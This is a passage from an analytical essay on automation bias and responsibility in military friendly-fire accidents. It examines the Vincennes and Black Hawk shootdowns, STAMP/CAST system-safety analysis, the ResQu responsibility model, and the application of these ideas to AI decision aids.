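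People who knew least about AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those with some knowledge of AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

Switching can be reasonable, though. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice, so the curve is better evidence of how much people relied on the AI than of whether they relied on it too much.

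Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice for themselves:

| | Public | Cadets |
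|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is most useful to an investigator because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and practice scores. By that measure, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. They also paid more attention to the adviser's record, and switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested.

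The third row is harder to interpret. It has about as many rounds as we would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, so some of these "rejections" may be cases in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer. Kahn and colleagues warn that a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

They suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets volunteered, were better at the task from the start (77% correct in practice, compared with 52% for the public), and took the survey three years after the public did. They were also students working at a screen, under no real threat. The task could not measure errors of omission.

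Still, the design is useful to investigators because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. When someone switched from right to wrong, the advice had clearly changed the answer. Most military systems show the label first, so nobody can later tell what the officer would have thought without it. If a system recorded the officer's own judgement before displaying the recommendation, even in a sample of cases, an inquiry could much more easily separate that judgement from the recommendation's influence. An air-defence crew may not have time for this, but reviewers of a target list often would.

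Making the machine more accurate does not remove the problem. A 2016 review of automation research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has little reason to check the next one.

### How the Army and Navy trained their crews

An organization can also teach its people to trust a machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire without human input.

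The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the training emphasized "rote drills" over judgement. Patriot crews came to trust the system without question, according to the CSET comparison, and in some of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003 a person confirmed a wrong identification. If an army trains its crews to accept what the screen shows, and a crew then accepts a wrong identification, the crew makes the immediate error, but its habit of trusting the screen has an organizational cause.

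The Navy tended to rely on people more than automation to identify aircraft. Several sailors take part in each identification, even when Aegis could make it automatically. A Navy training manual also warned that the equipment for identification friend or foe (IFF), the radio exchange by which aircraft identify themselves, might be malfunctioning. But distrusting a machine is not always safer. The same manual told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct IFF reply.

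The comparison makes it plausible that doctrine affects how much people rely on a machine, but it can't measure the effect. Patriot crews had to prepare for ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for human judgement, so the two services had different reasons for their choices. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the Navy's disaster with Aegis, and may partly reflect what the service learned from it.

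### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, and the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) combines his findings with the comments of his superiors.

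Fogarty had the ship's data tapes, which showed that the Aegis system had tracked the aircraft accurately. The aircraft climbed steadily from take-off, stayed inside its assigned air corridor, and was at about 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Its IFF equipment sent only a Mode III code, which civilian and military aircraft both use.

The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The mistake about the type of aircraft began when the sailor in charge of identification saw a Mode II code, which only military aircraft use, on a separate IFF display. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his console as it left the airport, but the display kept receiving signals from the area around the airport as the airliner flew away, because an operator had to move the coverage area by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio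 signals much further than normal, and Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. After the code appeared, another crew member tagged the track as an F-14 on the ship's large screen.

The second mistake is harder to explain. In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress distorts new information to fit a story he already believes. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused range with altitude, or that others might have misheard his range reports as altitudes.

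The crew could check the aircraft's altitude, but doing so was awkward. The large screen in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed, so an officer had to select the track and read a number on a small display at his own console. The captain was watching the gunboats and relied on his senior air-defence officer, who did not check the altitude on his own display. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. The captain had first heard of the possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire.

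Crootof calls automation bias "a primary cause" of the shootdown. She writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner with a fighter's icon and that the crew ignored hard data, such as a fighter being half the size of a passenger plane. Fogarty's findings contradict both points. A person added the F-14 tag, and the ship's radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size. The CSET comparison and the cadet study make the opposite mistake of stating that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It supplied a position, a speed, an altitude and a code, and people had to decide what these meant.

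A weaker version of Crootof's claim still holds. The crew gave too much weight to one brief reading from a machine, and the F-14 tag made the mistake look like an established fact. But the crew then disregarded a lot of correct data from other machines. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. Confirmation bias, which Crootof blames for the Afghan strikes, fits the evidence better.

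The fault lay partly in the system's design, although the press first reported it as entirely human. When the findings leaked, Time's headline was *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Aegis "functioned as designed", in Fogarty's words, but the design let an operator attach one aircraft's code to another's track, which is an integration fault. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into making the IFF setting follow the selected aircraft and showing altitude on the large screen. The Navy had also sent the ship to the Gulf early, so the crew missed two exercises that normally precede such a deployment, and the captain had moved an inexperienced officer into a key air-defence post.

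Fogarty's superiors disagreed about which of these mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the report was probably not decisive. He also argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. All of them had the same second-by-second record, but it couldn't show what the captain would have done with different information.

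They also differed over operator error. Crist censured the air-defence officer for passing on the descent reports without checking them. Crowe replied that nobody can double-check every report during a battle, and the defence secretary withdrew the censure. Crist, Crowe and Fogarty all judged the captain by what he had heard and seen at the time, much as the reasonable-commander standard requires, and found that he had acted properly, but all three were senior officers assessing their own service's conduct.

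The tapes were essential because witnesses' memories were unreliable. Several sailors remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet, an altitude it passed through only while falling, about half a minute after the first missile hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe's first public account also described the plane as diving and outside its usual corridor. But the tapes had an important gap, because they did not show what the captain and his senior air-defence officer had done at their consoles.

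### Measuring the human share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a model for quantifying how much a person contributes when working with a machine. It distinguishes role responsibility, the duties an organization assigns to the person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on the outcome, and the model measures only causal responsibility.

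It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has 0. For yes-or-no decisions, call the machine's output Y and the person's action X. The person's share is:

share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the total uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. An operator who always follows the machine has a share of 0, and one who ignores it has a share of 1.

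Suppose a machine flags half of all cases and the operator overrides 10% of its outputs, whether they are flags or not. The operator still acts in half of all cases, so H(X) is 1 bit. The uncertainty left once the output is known is:

H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

The operator's share is therefore about 0.47. If the operator overrides only 1% of outputs, the share is about 0.08. The share differs from the percentage of decisions the operator changes. It rises quickly at first because even occasional overrides make the result much harder to predict.

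Douer and Meyer's 2019 paper incorrectly expands the formula's numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about X and Y together. The correct term to subtract is H(Y). The error makes no difference in the example above, because X and Y each have an entropy of 1 bit. But if the machine flagged only 10% of cases and the operator again overrode 10% of outputs, the correct share would be 0.69, while the printed version would give 0.38.

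In two laboratory experiments reported in the same paper, the model's predictions correlated strongly with participants' actual share of influence and with the share they felt they had. The exception was people who were bad at the task and had a much better machine to help them, who relied on it too little and so had more influence than they should have.

The model measures an operator's influence, not their skill. An operator who overrides 10% of outputs at random has the same share as one who catches real mistakes. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has a share of 0, because the output still fully determines the action. The figure is also an average over many cases in stable conditions, so it can't show how much an officer contributed to a particular shootdown.

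Douer and Meyer describe an older model for single events that gives each agent a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent's action. In the airfield shootdown, the outcome already depended on the officer's decision to fire, so N is 0 and the officer scores 1. If two classifiers make the same mistake and either label is enough to trigger the recommendation, N is 1 for each classifier and each scores 1/2. The scores need not add up to 1.

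### Why low influence need not mean low duty

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, an operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors gives a false alert. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the tank is empty 99.8% of the time. Checking the tank costs the factory about 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full tank costs about 5,000. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, which gives the operator a share of 0.

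The researchers then told five employees about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the person in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the two managers and a production worker gave answers similar to the supervisor's. All five knew the outcome, so hindsight may have influenced them, but five people with different jobs are too few to show whether it did.

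The supervisor had a reasonable point, however. In the story, the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called to ask. The calculation allowed only two choices, to flush the tank or to walk over and inspect it. A call would have taken much less time than a 15-minute inspection, and including it might have changed the best policy and the share of 0 that followed from it. An inquiry into a shootdown also has to be careful about which options it considers, since a call to the control tower may be the one that mattered.

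A reviewer can also have a duty despite having little or no causal influence. One who overrides 1% of a machine's targets has a causal share of about 0.08, but that 1% may include every school and hospital on the list, and catching them may be the reason for having a reviewer. A reviewer who approves everything without looking has a share of 0, but it would be absurd if neglecting the job removed the duty to do it.

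An officer with no second source and no time to use one can do little except agree with the machine. Blaming that officer would make them what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled.

Investigators can separate these cases by asking how much a careful person could have achieved in the same job. In the earlier example of 50 false targets, hurried reviewers stopped 15, and better review would have stopped 40. If the reviewers had enough time to stop 40, the difference of 25 is evidence of operator error. If their headquarters had given them only 20 seconds for each target, the headquarters was responsible for fixing that.

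## The case for treating the accident as a failure of the whole system

Investigators who treat an accident as a failure of the whole system study the software, the crew, the commanders and the rules together. Suppose a headquarters allowed its reviewers 20 seconds for each target. That limit may have seemed reasonable if its superiors wanted more strikes a day and nobody told it how many false targets the reviewers were missing. The investigators would ask why nobody told it and who could have slowed the pace.

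Sociologists, psychologists and engineers have developed this view, mostly since the 1980s. They disagree about much of it, above all about whether anyone can prevent such accidents.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are failures of the whole system. He formed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small local fault grew into a crisis that the operators misread. In his view, accidents become inevitable in systems that combine two properties. The first is complex interactions, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't follow. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow classified nuclear plants as having both properties, whereas a university is complex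 but loosely coupled, so trouble in one department rarely spreads to another.

Perrow also doubted that extra safety devices would help much, since each one adds interactions. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Its booster joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. The first seal's failure led to the second's, and having a second seal had helped persuade managers that a cold-weather launch was safe.

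Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied by studying organizations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. In these organizations, in a phrase from *Organizing for Reliability*, "the first error was the last trial". Their staff looked constantly for small failures, distrusted simple explanations and practised recovering from surprises, and anyone could halt operations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) reports that the US Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner.

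Leveson, Dulac and colleagues think both sides misclassified the systems they argued about. Perrow's chart puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, yet no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident and airliners rarely crash. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some systems' coupling from their accident records, which would make his argument circular. Engineers made air traffic control, the other side's favourite example, loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

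The accident rates don't quite refute Perrow, who claimed that such accidents were bound to happen eventually, not that they would be common. But his prediction is of little use to an investigator because it doesn't say when they will happen. The practical disagreement is about remedies. Perrow's argument suggests giving up some technologies, the reliability researchers would change how people work, and engineers such as Leveson would redesign the system so that the dangerous combination can't arise.

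### Latent failures and drift

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason separates active failures, which do harm at once, from latent failures, which lie dormant until something triggers them. This distinction helps connect an accident with decisions made long before it. In the airfield shootdown, the officer's shot was an active failure and the cancelled exercise was a latent one. Reason compared latent failures to germs that a healthy body carries for years. He pictured an organization's defences as layers with gaps, and an accident as the rare moment when the gaps line up.

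His main statistics came from the nuclear industry, which had traced 180 events to 387 root causes. People had created at least 92% of the causes, but operators had initiated only about 8%. That 8% matches a single category, failure to follow procedures. Adding miscommunication and lack of knowledge or training would raise the operators' share to about 21%. Their share depends on how one sorts the causes, but it is a minority on either count.

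James Reason thought it largely futile to try to prevent unsafe acts one at a time. Poor training can cause many different mistakes, so an organization prevents more of them by improving its training than by forbidding the latest one.

The gaps also grow. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that organizations under pressure migrate towards accidents. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarizes his model as people moving away from high costs and heavy workloads, and so towards the boundary of safe operation. This can happen without anyone deciding to be unsafe, because each shortcut saves a little effort and most do no visible harm, so people keep taking them.

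The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a related process in her study of the Challenger disaster. Engineers at first treated seal damage on earlier flights as a problem. After each safe return they reclassified it as an acceptable risk, until damage that the design had never allowed for seemed routine. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Her account explains why people who depart from a standard under the pressure Rasmussen described stop noticing that they have done so.

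Perrow's theory and that of his critics may also be compatible. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that the two theories fit different stages of an organization's life. At first, people follow well-designed procedures, and the organization is as reliable as La Porte and Roberts describe. Over time, separate groups develop different habits. If an emergency or an unusual mission suddenly requires these groups to work closely together, their habits clash, and the resulting accident resembles the ones Perrow describes.

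### Accidents as failures of control

STAMP, a theory developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a set of constraints that somebody or something has to enforce, such as "the battery must not fire at friendly aircraft". In *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012), she explains accidents by asking why the existing controls did not enforce those constraints.

A controller can be a person, a program or an organization. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists what a controller needs: a goal, a means of acting, feedback about the process it controls, and a model of that process. A person's model is a set of beliefs, and a program's may be a few variables. If the model no longer matches the process, the controller may take a harmful action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. For example, an officer who wrongly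 believes that the next friendly flight is three hours away can follow every rule and still fire at an airliner.

In Leveson's theory, accidents have no root cause. This is the main way she differs from engineers who look for a faulty part, and from a simple version of Reason's model in which something has gone wrong at every layer. Two components can each do exactly what their designers intended and still cause an accident through their interaction.

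CAST, the accident analysis method built on the theory, turns this into a procedure. The analysts name the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it. They draw the control structure to show who directed whom and what information came back. They list the events, then work upwards from the physical equipment. At each level they identify what the controller was supposed to do, what it did, what it believed, and why the action made sense with the information available. Finally, they examine coordination problems and changes over time, and make recommendations. The steps can overlap, because analysts often return to one level after discovering something at another.

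### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were part of Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. They were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. The crew of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, was supposed to be controlling both flights.

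In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey tried out the new theory on the case, and Leveson later expanded the analysis in her book. They defined the hazard as mistaking a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and shooting at it. The constraint at the lowest level was that nobody should fire at friendly aircraft.

The pilots controlled the weapons, and controllers aboard the AWACS directed the pilots. One controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. The AWACS also carried an officer called the Airborne Command Element, who could stop an engagement. On the ground, an Army headquarters ran the helicopter missions and an air headquarters ran the fighters. The two chains of command met only at the commander of the whole task force.

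The helicopters entered the zone about an hour before the fighters, landed, and took off again for a town deep inside the zone. Mountains then blocked their signals, and the symbol that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the AWACS screens. The lead F-15 pilot detected a slow, low aircraft and checked it by IFF in two ways. The helicopters were using the wrong code for the first check. On the other check, a friendly reply appeared for about a second and then vanished, which nobody has fully explained. He reported the contact to the AWACS twice, but nobody told him that friendly helicopters were in the area. Each fighter made one pass to look, too fast and too far away to see the markings. The lead pilot identified the helicopters as Iraqi Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", meaning only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as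 agreement, and both pilots fired.

The next step in CAST is to reconstruct what each person believed:

| Person | Belief | Why it made sense |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawk pilots | They had the right IFF code and radio frequency | The Army's copy of the daily flight orders differed from the Air Force's, and no controller told them to change |
| Lead F-15 pilot | No friendly helicopters were in the zone | His orders listed none, and nearly everyone involved had told him there were none |
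| Controller for flights to and from the zone | The helicopters were near its edge | They seldom went further, and he did not know the code name of their destination |
| Task force commander | The AWACS tracked the helicopters, and every squadron had their schedule | He had often flown in the helicopters and heard them report, and his own F-16 squadron had the schedule |

The training photographs also contributed to the lead pilot's mistake about the type of helicopter. The Army had supplied them, and they showed Black Hawks from the ground. None showed the extra fuel tanks that these helicopters carried on stub wings. The tanks made them look more like Hinds.

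The commander's belief shows how poor feedback can mislead someone who is trying to stay informed. His F-16 squadron had the schedule only because its leader had made a special effort to get it, since F-16s sometimes flew low. F-15s didn't fly low missions, and the leader of the F-15 squadron had not asked for the schedule. The commander saw the only fighter squadron that knew about the helicopters and assumed the others knew too. Nobody carried out formal checks that would have corrected him.

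The radio frequency shows why CAST analysts examine the level above the operators before they settle on operator error. The Black Hawk pilots stayed on the wrong frequency for the zone, but changing it would not have let them talk to the fighters, because the F-15s had anti-jamming radios that the helicopters lacked. The F-15 pilots would have had to switch to an ordinary mode. Their orders told them to do so for several other types of aircraft but did not mention Black Hawks. The task force commander testified that his staff had presented the old frequency to him as a safety measure. The Black Hawk pilots' omission therefore fails the counterfactual test on its own, and the integration fault lay between two sets of orders.

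### How practice drifted from the rules

Scott Snook, an Army officer who had survived friendly fire and held a doctorate in organizational behaviour, studied how such mismatches developed. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), he calls the process practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He concludes that everyone had behaved much as one would expect.

The handling of the helicopters is an example. The controller for incoming flights was supposed to hand aircraft over to the zone's controller when they reached its edge. Helicopters usually crossed the edge only briefly, so the crews saved effort by not handing them over. This worked until the helicopters flew deep into the zone and the zone's controller didn't know they were there. The AWACS surveillance staff also thought they were supposed to track aircraft only south of the zone, while the controllers thought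 surveillance was tracking unknown aircraft everywhere.

Other controls had weakened too. When the task force's mission changed in 1991, it abolished the post that coordinated the Army and air headquarters. The AWACS crew was working together for the first time. It had done one simulator session instead of the required two, and the simulation did not list Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft. Two representatives of experienced crews were aboard to help, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area to read and nap.

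Helicopter pilots had warned six months before the shootdown that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, and commanders had held a safety meeting about undisciplined flying a week before it. But the operation had run for 1,109 days, by its commander's count, without such an accident. A clean record of that length is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true risk had averaged one shootdown every two years, there would still have been about a 22% chance of going that long without one. At an average of one a year, the chance would have been about 5%.

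### What the search for a culprit found

The military investigated 14 officers for possible offences. It court-martialled one, the senior director of the AWACS crew, who was acquitted. Ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. The Air Force's chief of staff later judged that some officers' performance reports did not reflect their failures. He barred the two F-15 pilots from flying duties for three years and three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least as long. These figures come from *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the GAO, the US Congress's investigative agency.

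Official explanations varied widely in scope. An Air Force task force of more than 120 people named two breakdowns in individual performance: the AWACS crew gave the pilots an inaccurate picture, and the pilots misidentified the helicopters. The defence secretary listed both and added that IFF had failed and that the helicopters had not been integrated into the operation. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes.

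Leveson argues that reducing the accident to four causes kept people from learning from it. She is right about the summary, but her analysis differs less from the official inquiry than she suggests. The accident board's own chain of events began with the task force's failure to give clear guidance and included confusion between headquarters about their responsibilities. People could also see without STAMP that the two services needed to share a schedule. Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders had added helicopter flight times to the daily orders, and a later Air Force team made about 140 recommendations.

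The system analyses better explain why the problem lasted. The board reported that nobody had integrated the helicopters into air operations, and the reconstruction of the commander's beliefs explains why he thought this had been done. Without that explanation, an organization might publish the helicopter schedule but still leave its next commander to judge the operation by whichever squadron he flies with.

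The search for guilt also made the evidence less reliable. The pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and their accounts immediately after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave a week later. The investigators had to rely heavily on these accounts because the lead pilot had not switched on his cockpit recorder or asked his wingman to switch on his. As a result, Leveson, Allen and Storey had to leave several questions about motive open.

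### What a learned model changes

Leveson's theory already treats software as a controller, so the few changes needed to include AI concern how people control the software. Engineers shape how a learned model represents the world only indirectly, by choosing its data and the quantity it predicts, so the control structure should include those choices.

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) shows how much can depend on such a choice. Walsh and Schulker, data scientists at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, applied CAST to a health system's model that chose patients for extra care. The model scored each patient's risk, automatically enrolled those above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to a doctor. Black patients in the programme were much sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested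 that others who needed care had missed out.

The engineers had trained the model to predict insurance costs as a substitute for medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so their costs are lower. The model could predict costs correctly and still give those patients too low a priority. Someone who checked its predictions against the insurance records might have found no model error.

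Walsh and Schulker then ask why each controller allowed this. The engineers knew little about the social context and had no better measure available. The administrators approved a model they could not inspect. The doctors trusted it or had similar biases. None received feedback about who was getting care. Their recommendations include predicting the number of a patient's chronic illnesses instead, publishing anonymous results, and using the model to audit doctors' decisions. They warn that putting a doctor in charge would help only if the doctor did not share the model's bias.

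If engineers trained a targeting model to predict which targets past reviewers had approved, it would learn the reviewers' mistakes along with their good judgements. If the same reviewers then checked the model, they would catch few of those mistakes.

Engineers also hear about fewer of a model's errors when the crew is good at catching them. Suppose the classifier at the airfield labels a transport plane a missile and the officer overrules it. Nobody dies, and unless the system records the disagreement, the engineers who could fix the model never learn of the error.

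Dobbe points out that a human controller needs a model of the AI as well as of the outside world. Updates to the AI can make the controller's model of it obsolete. For example, a crew may have learned to distrust the classifier on steep approaches. If a new version handles those well but often mistakes drones for aircraft, the crew will check the wrong tracks. Leveson uses the term "asynchronous evolution" for cases like this, where one part of a system changes and another does not, as happened with the radios over Iraq.

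Dobbe recommends expecting models to fail and placing limits on them from outside. After a fatal crash in 2016 involving a Tesla on Autopilot, American investigators found that the car's design had let the driver rely too much on the automation and that the system could not identify the truck crossing the car's path. Reminding drivers to stay alert does little about either problem. Dobbe suggests preventing prolonged inattention and allowing the vision system to operate only where its errors can't lead to a hazardous situation.

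Dietterich goes further and argues that nobody should use an AI system where the organization around it can't be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 events. It found 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alerts were wrong. Staff at an event could check each alert before acting, but an officer facing someone who might be armed could not, so Dietterich thinks body cameras should not have the same tool. An investigator could similarly ask whether a weapon's crew ever had the time and people to handle the errors its buyers knew about.

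Dietterich also wants AI to monitor the human team for complacency or overconfidence and to stop operations when it detects either. Perrow's warning about safety devices applies to such a monitor, because one intended to prevent deaths could cause them if it wrongly halted an air-defence battery during an attack.

Walsh and Schulker reviewed 100 AI incidents and found familiar kinds of losses and hazards, such as vehicles coming too close to people or authorities withholding benefits, though the unsafe actions and their remedies may be specific to AI. The familiar losses and hazards give some support for applying older safety theory to AI systems. However, the incidents came from a public database, and most military failures never appear in one.

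### Where to stop, and whether analysts agree

An analyst can keep asking why indefinitely. Leveson, Allen and Storey, for example, trace the AWACS crew's poor preparation to shrinking defence budgets and the fall of the Soviet Union. Analysts can also use CAST to study very different subjects. Brower (2025), in *Destructive Behaviors in Naval Shipyards*, applied it to the overhaul of an American aircraft carrier, because shipyard conditions may raise sailors' risk of suicide and substance abuse.

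Leveson limits the analysis to what the system's designers and operators can control. For example, the designers of a chemical plant are responsible for its valves, while the town is responsible for its hospitals. This limit is sensible, but it makes the result depend on who asked for the analysis. An air force would stop at its own training budget, while a parliament could ask why parliament had cut that budget. Leveson accepts that a thorough analysis may produce too many recommendations and that there is no algorithm for choosing among them.

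Analysts can also disagree about the facts that matter. Leveson presented STAMP as a route to a "less subjective understanding" of accidents, but those who studied the Black Hawk accident disagree about why the handover failed. Snook blames a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson, Allen and Storey reply that controllers did not normally hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side. A working terminal might have saved the helicopters if Snook is right, but probably not if the others are.

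*Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems* (Blane, Rafferty and Stanton, 2012) uses this accident to review how well such methods, including STAMP, handle accidents that involve several interacting systems. A comparison like this can show what each method tends to leave out, but not whether a method gives consistent results. To test that, researchers would have to have several teams analyze the same evidence separately and then compare their findings. McCarthy later applied STAMP to another friendly-fire incident in an MIT thesis, but more worked examples can't show whether the method is consistent either.

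A deeper difficulty is that most of the flaws were also present on days when nobody died. Any large organization has outdated plans and confused responsibilities, so an investigator who looks for them after an accident will find them. Reason himself wrote that his comparison with germs would fail if people could identify latent failures only after an accident.

The best reply is to look for them beforehand, in organizations with good and bad records. Reason cites a 1983 study comparing safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar. Top managers' concern with safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by an effective safety information system. This supports Leveson's emphasis on feedback, but it is little help in identifying which missing report mattered in a particular accident. Investigators still need the counterfactual test for that, along with an account of what was different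 on the day. Over Iraq, the helicopters had gone further into the zone than usual, and the crew controlling them was on its first day together.

### Who answers for a shared failure

The families of the dead have reason to distrust an explanation made up of 130 mistakes, because if everyone contributed, each person can blame the others. Leveson writes that no part of a system is more important than another and that analysts should avoid asking who was "more to blame". She adds that STAMP models will probably not be useful in lawsuits.

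She has good reasons for this. Organizations often blame the people with the least power or those closest to the event, and people who expect blame stop reporting errors. CAST also guards against hindsight bias by making analysts reconstruct what each person knew. But analysts can take the search for good reasons too far, and the Black Hawk case contains an example.

The fighter pilots had to report an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element but did not. Leveson, Allen and Storey suggest that they misunderstood the rules. But according to GAO, the accident board had evidence that the pilots knew about the requirement. The air headquarters had repeated the requirement about a week before the accident, after F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an intercept. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that the pilots had no need to hurry.

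The board left the omission out of its report. One of its representatives described the omission to GAO as an example of a general breakdown in command and control. The board also believed that the Airborne Command Element already knew about the intercept, so a report from the pilots might have changed nothing. That bears on whether the omission caused the accident, but the pilots could still have neglected a duty, and the phrase "general breakdown" makes that neglect hard to see.

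Defenders of the system view can reply that a control structure makes more people answerable, because it assigns every constraint to somebody. Without one, an inquiry into the Black Hawk shootdown might have ended with the pilots and the AWACS crew. The analysis also leads investigators to the officers who exempted helicopters from waiting for the fighters' sweep without telling the fighter pilots, and to those who abolished the coordinating post without replacing it.

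This reply works only if investigators also ask what each person knew and could have done. A CAST analysis provides most of the necessary facts but leaves the judgement to others. Where nobody had the duty to enforce a constraint, the person to question is whoever had the authority to assign it.

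## Air defences that shot down friendly aircraft, 2003 to 2026

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Several teams investigated and reached different conclusions, so these accidents are a better test of the three views than a case with a single inquiry.

Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. A battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals, but Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. In both shootdowns, the battery fired at an aircraft that its software had labelled a missile.

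### The last minutes of Tornado ZG710

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The summary gives only one clock time and one duration, so the order of events is clearer than their timing.

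Before the engines started, the ground crew tested only Mode 4, the encrypted mode of the Tornado's IFF, and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft also logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado responded to any IFF query during its mission. The most likely explanation was a failed power supply. Some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times, so the crew had no reason to suspect a problem.

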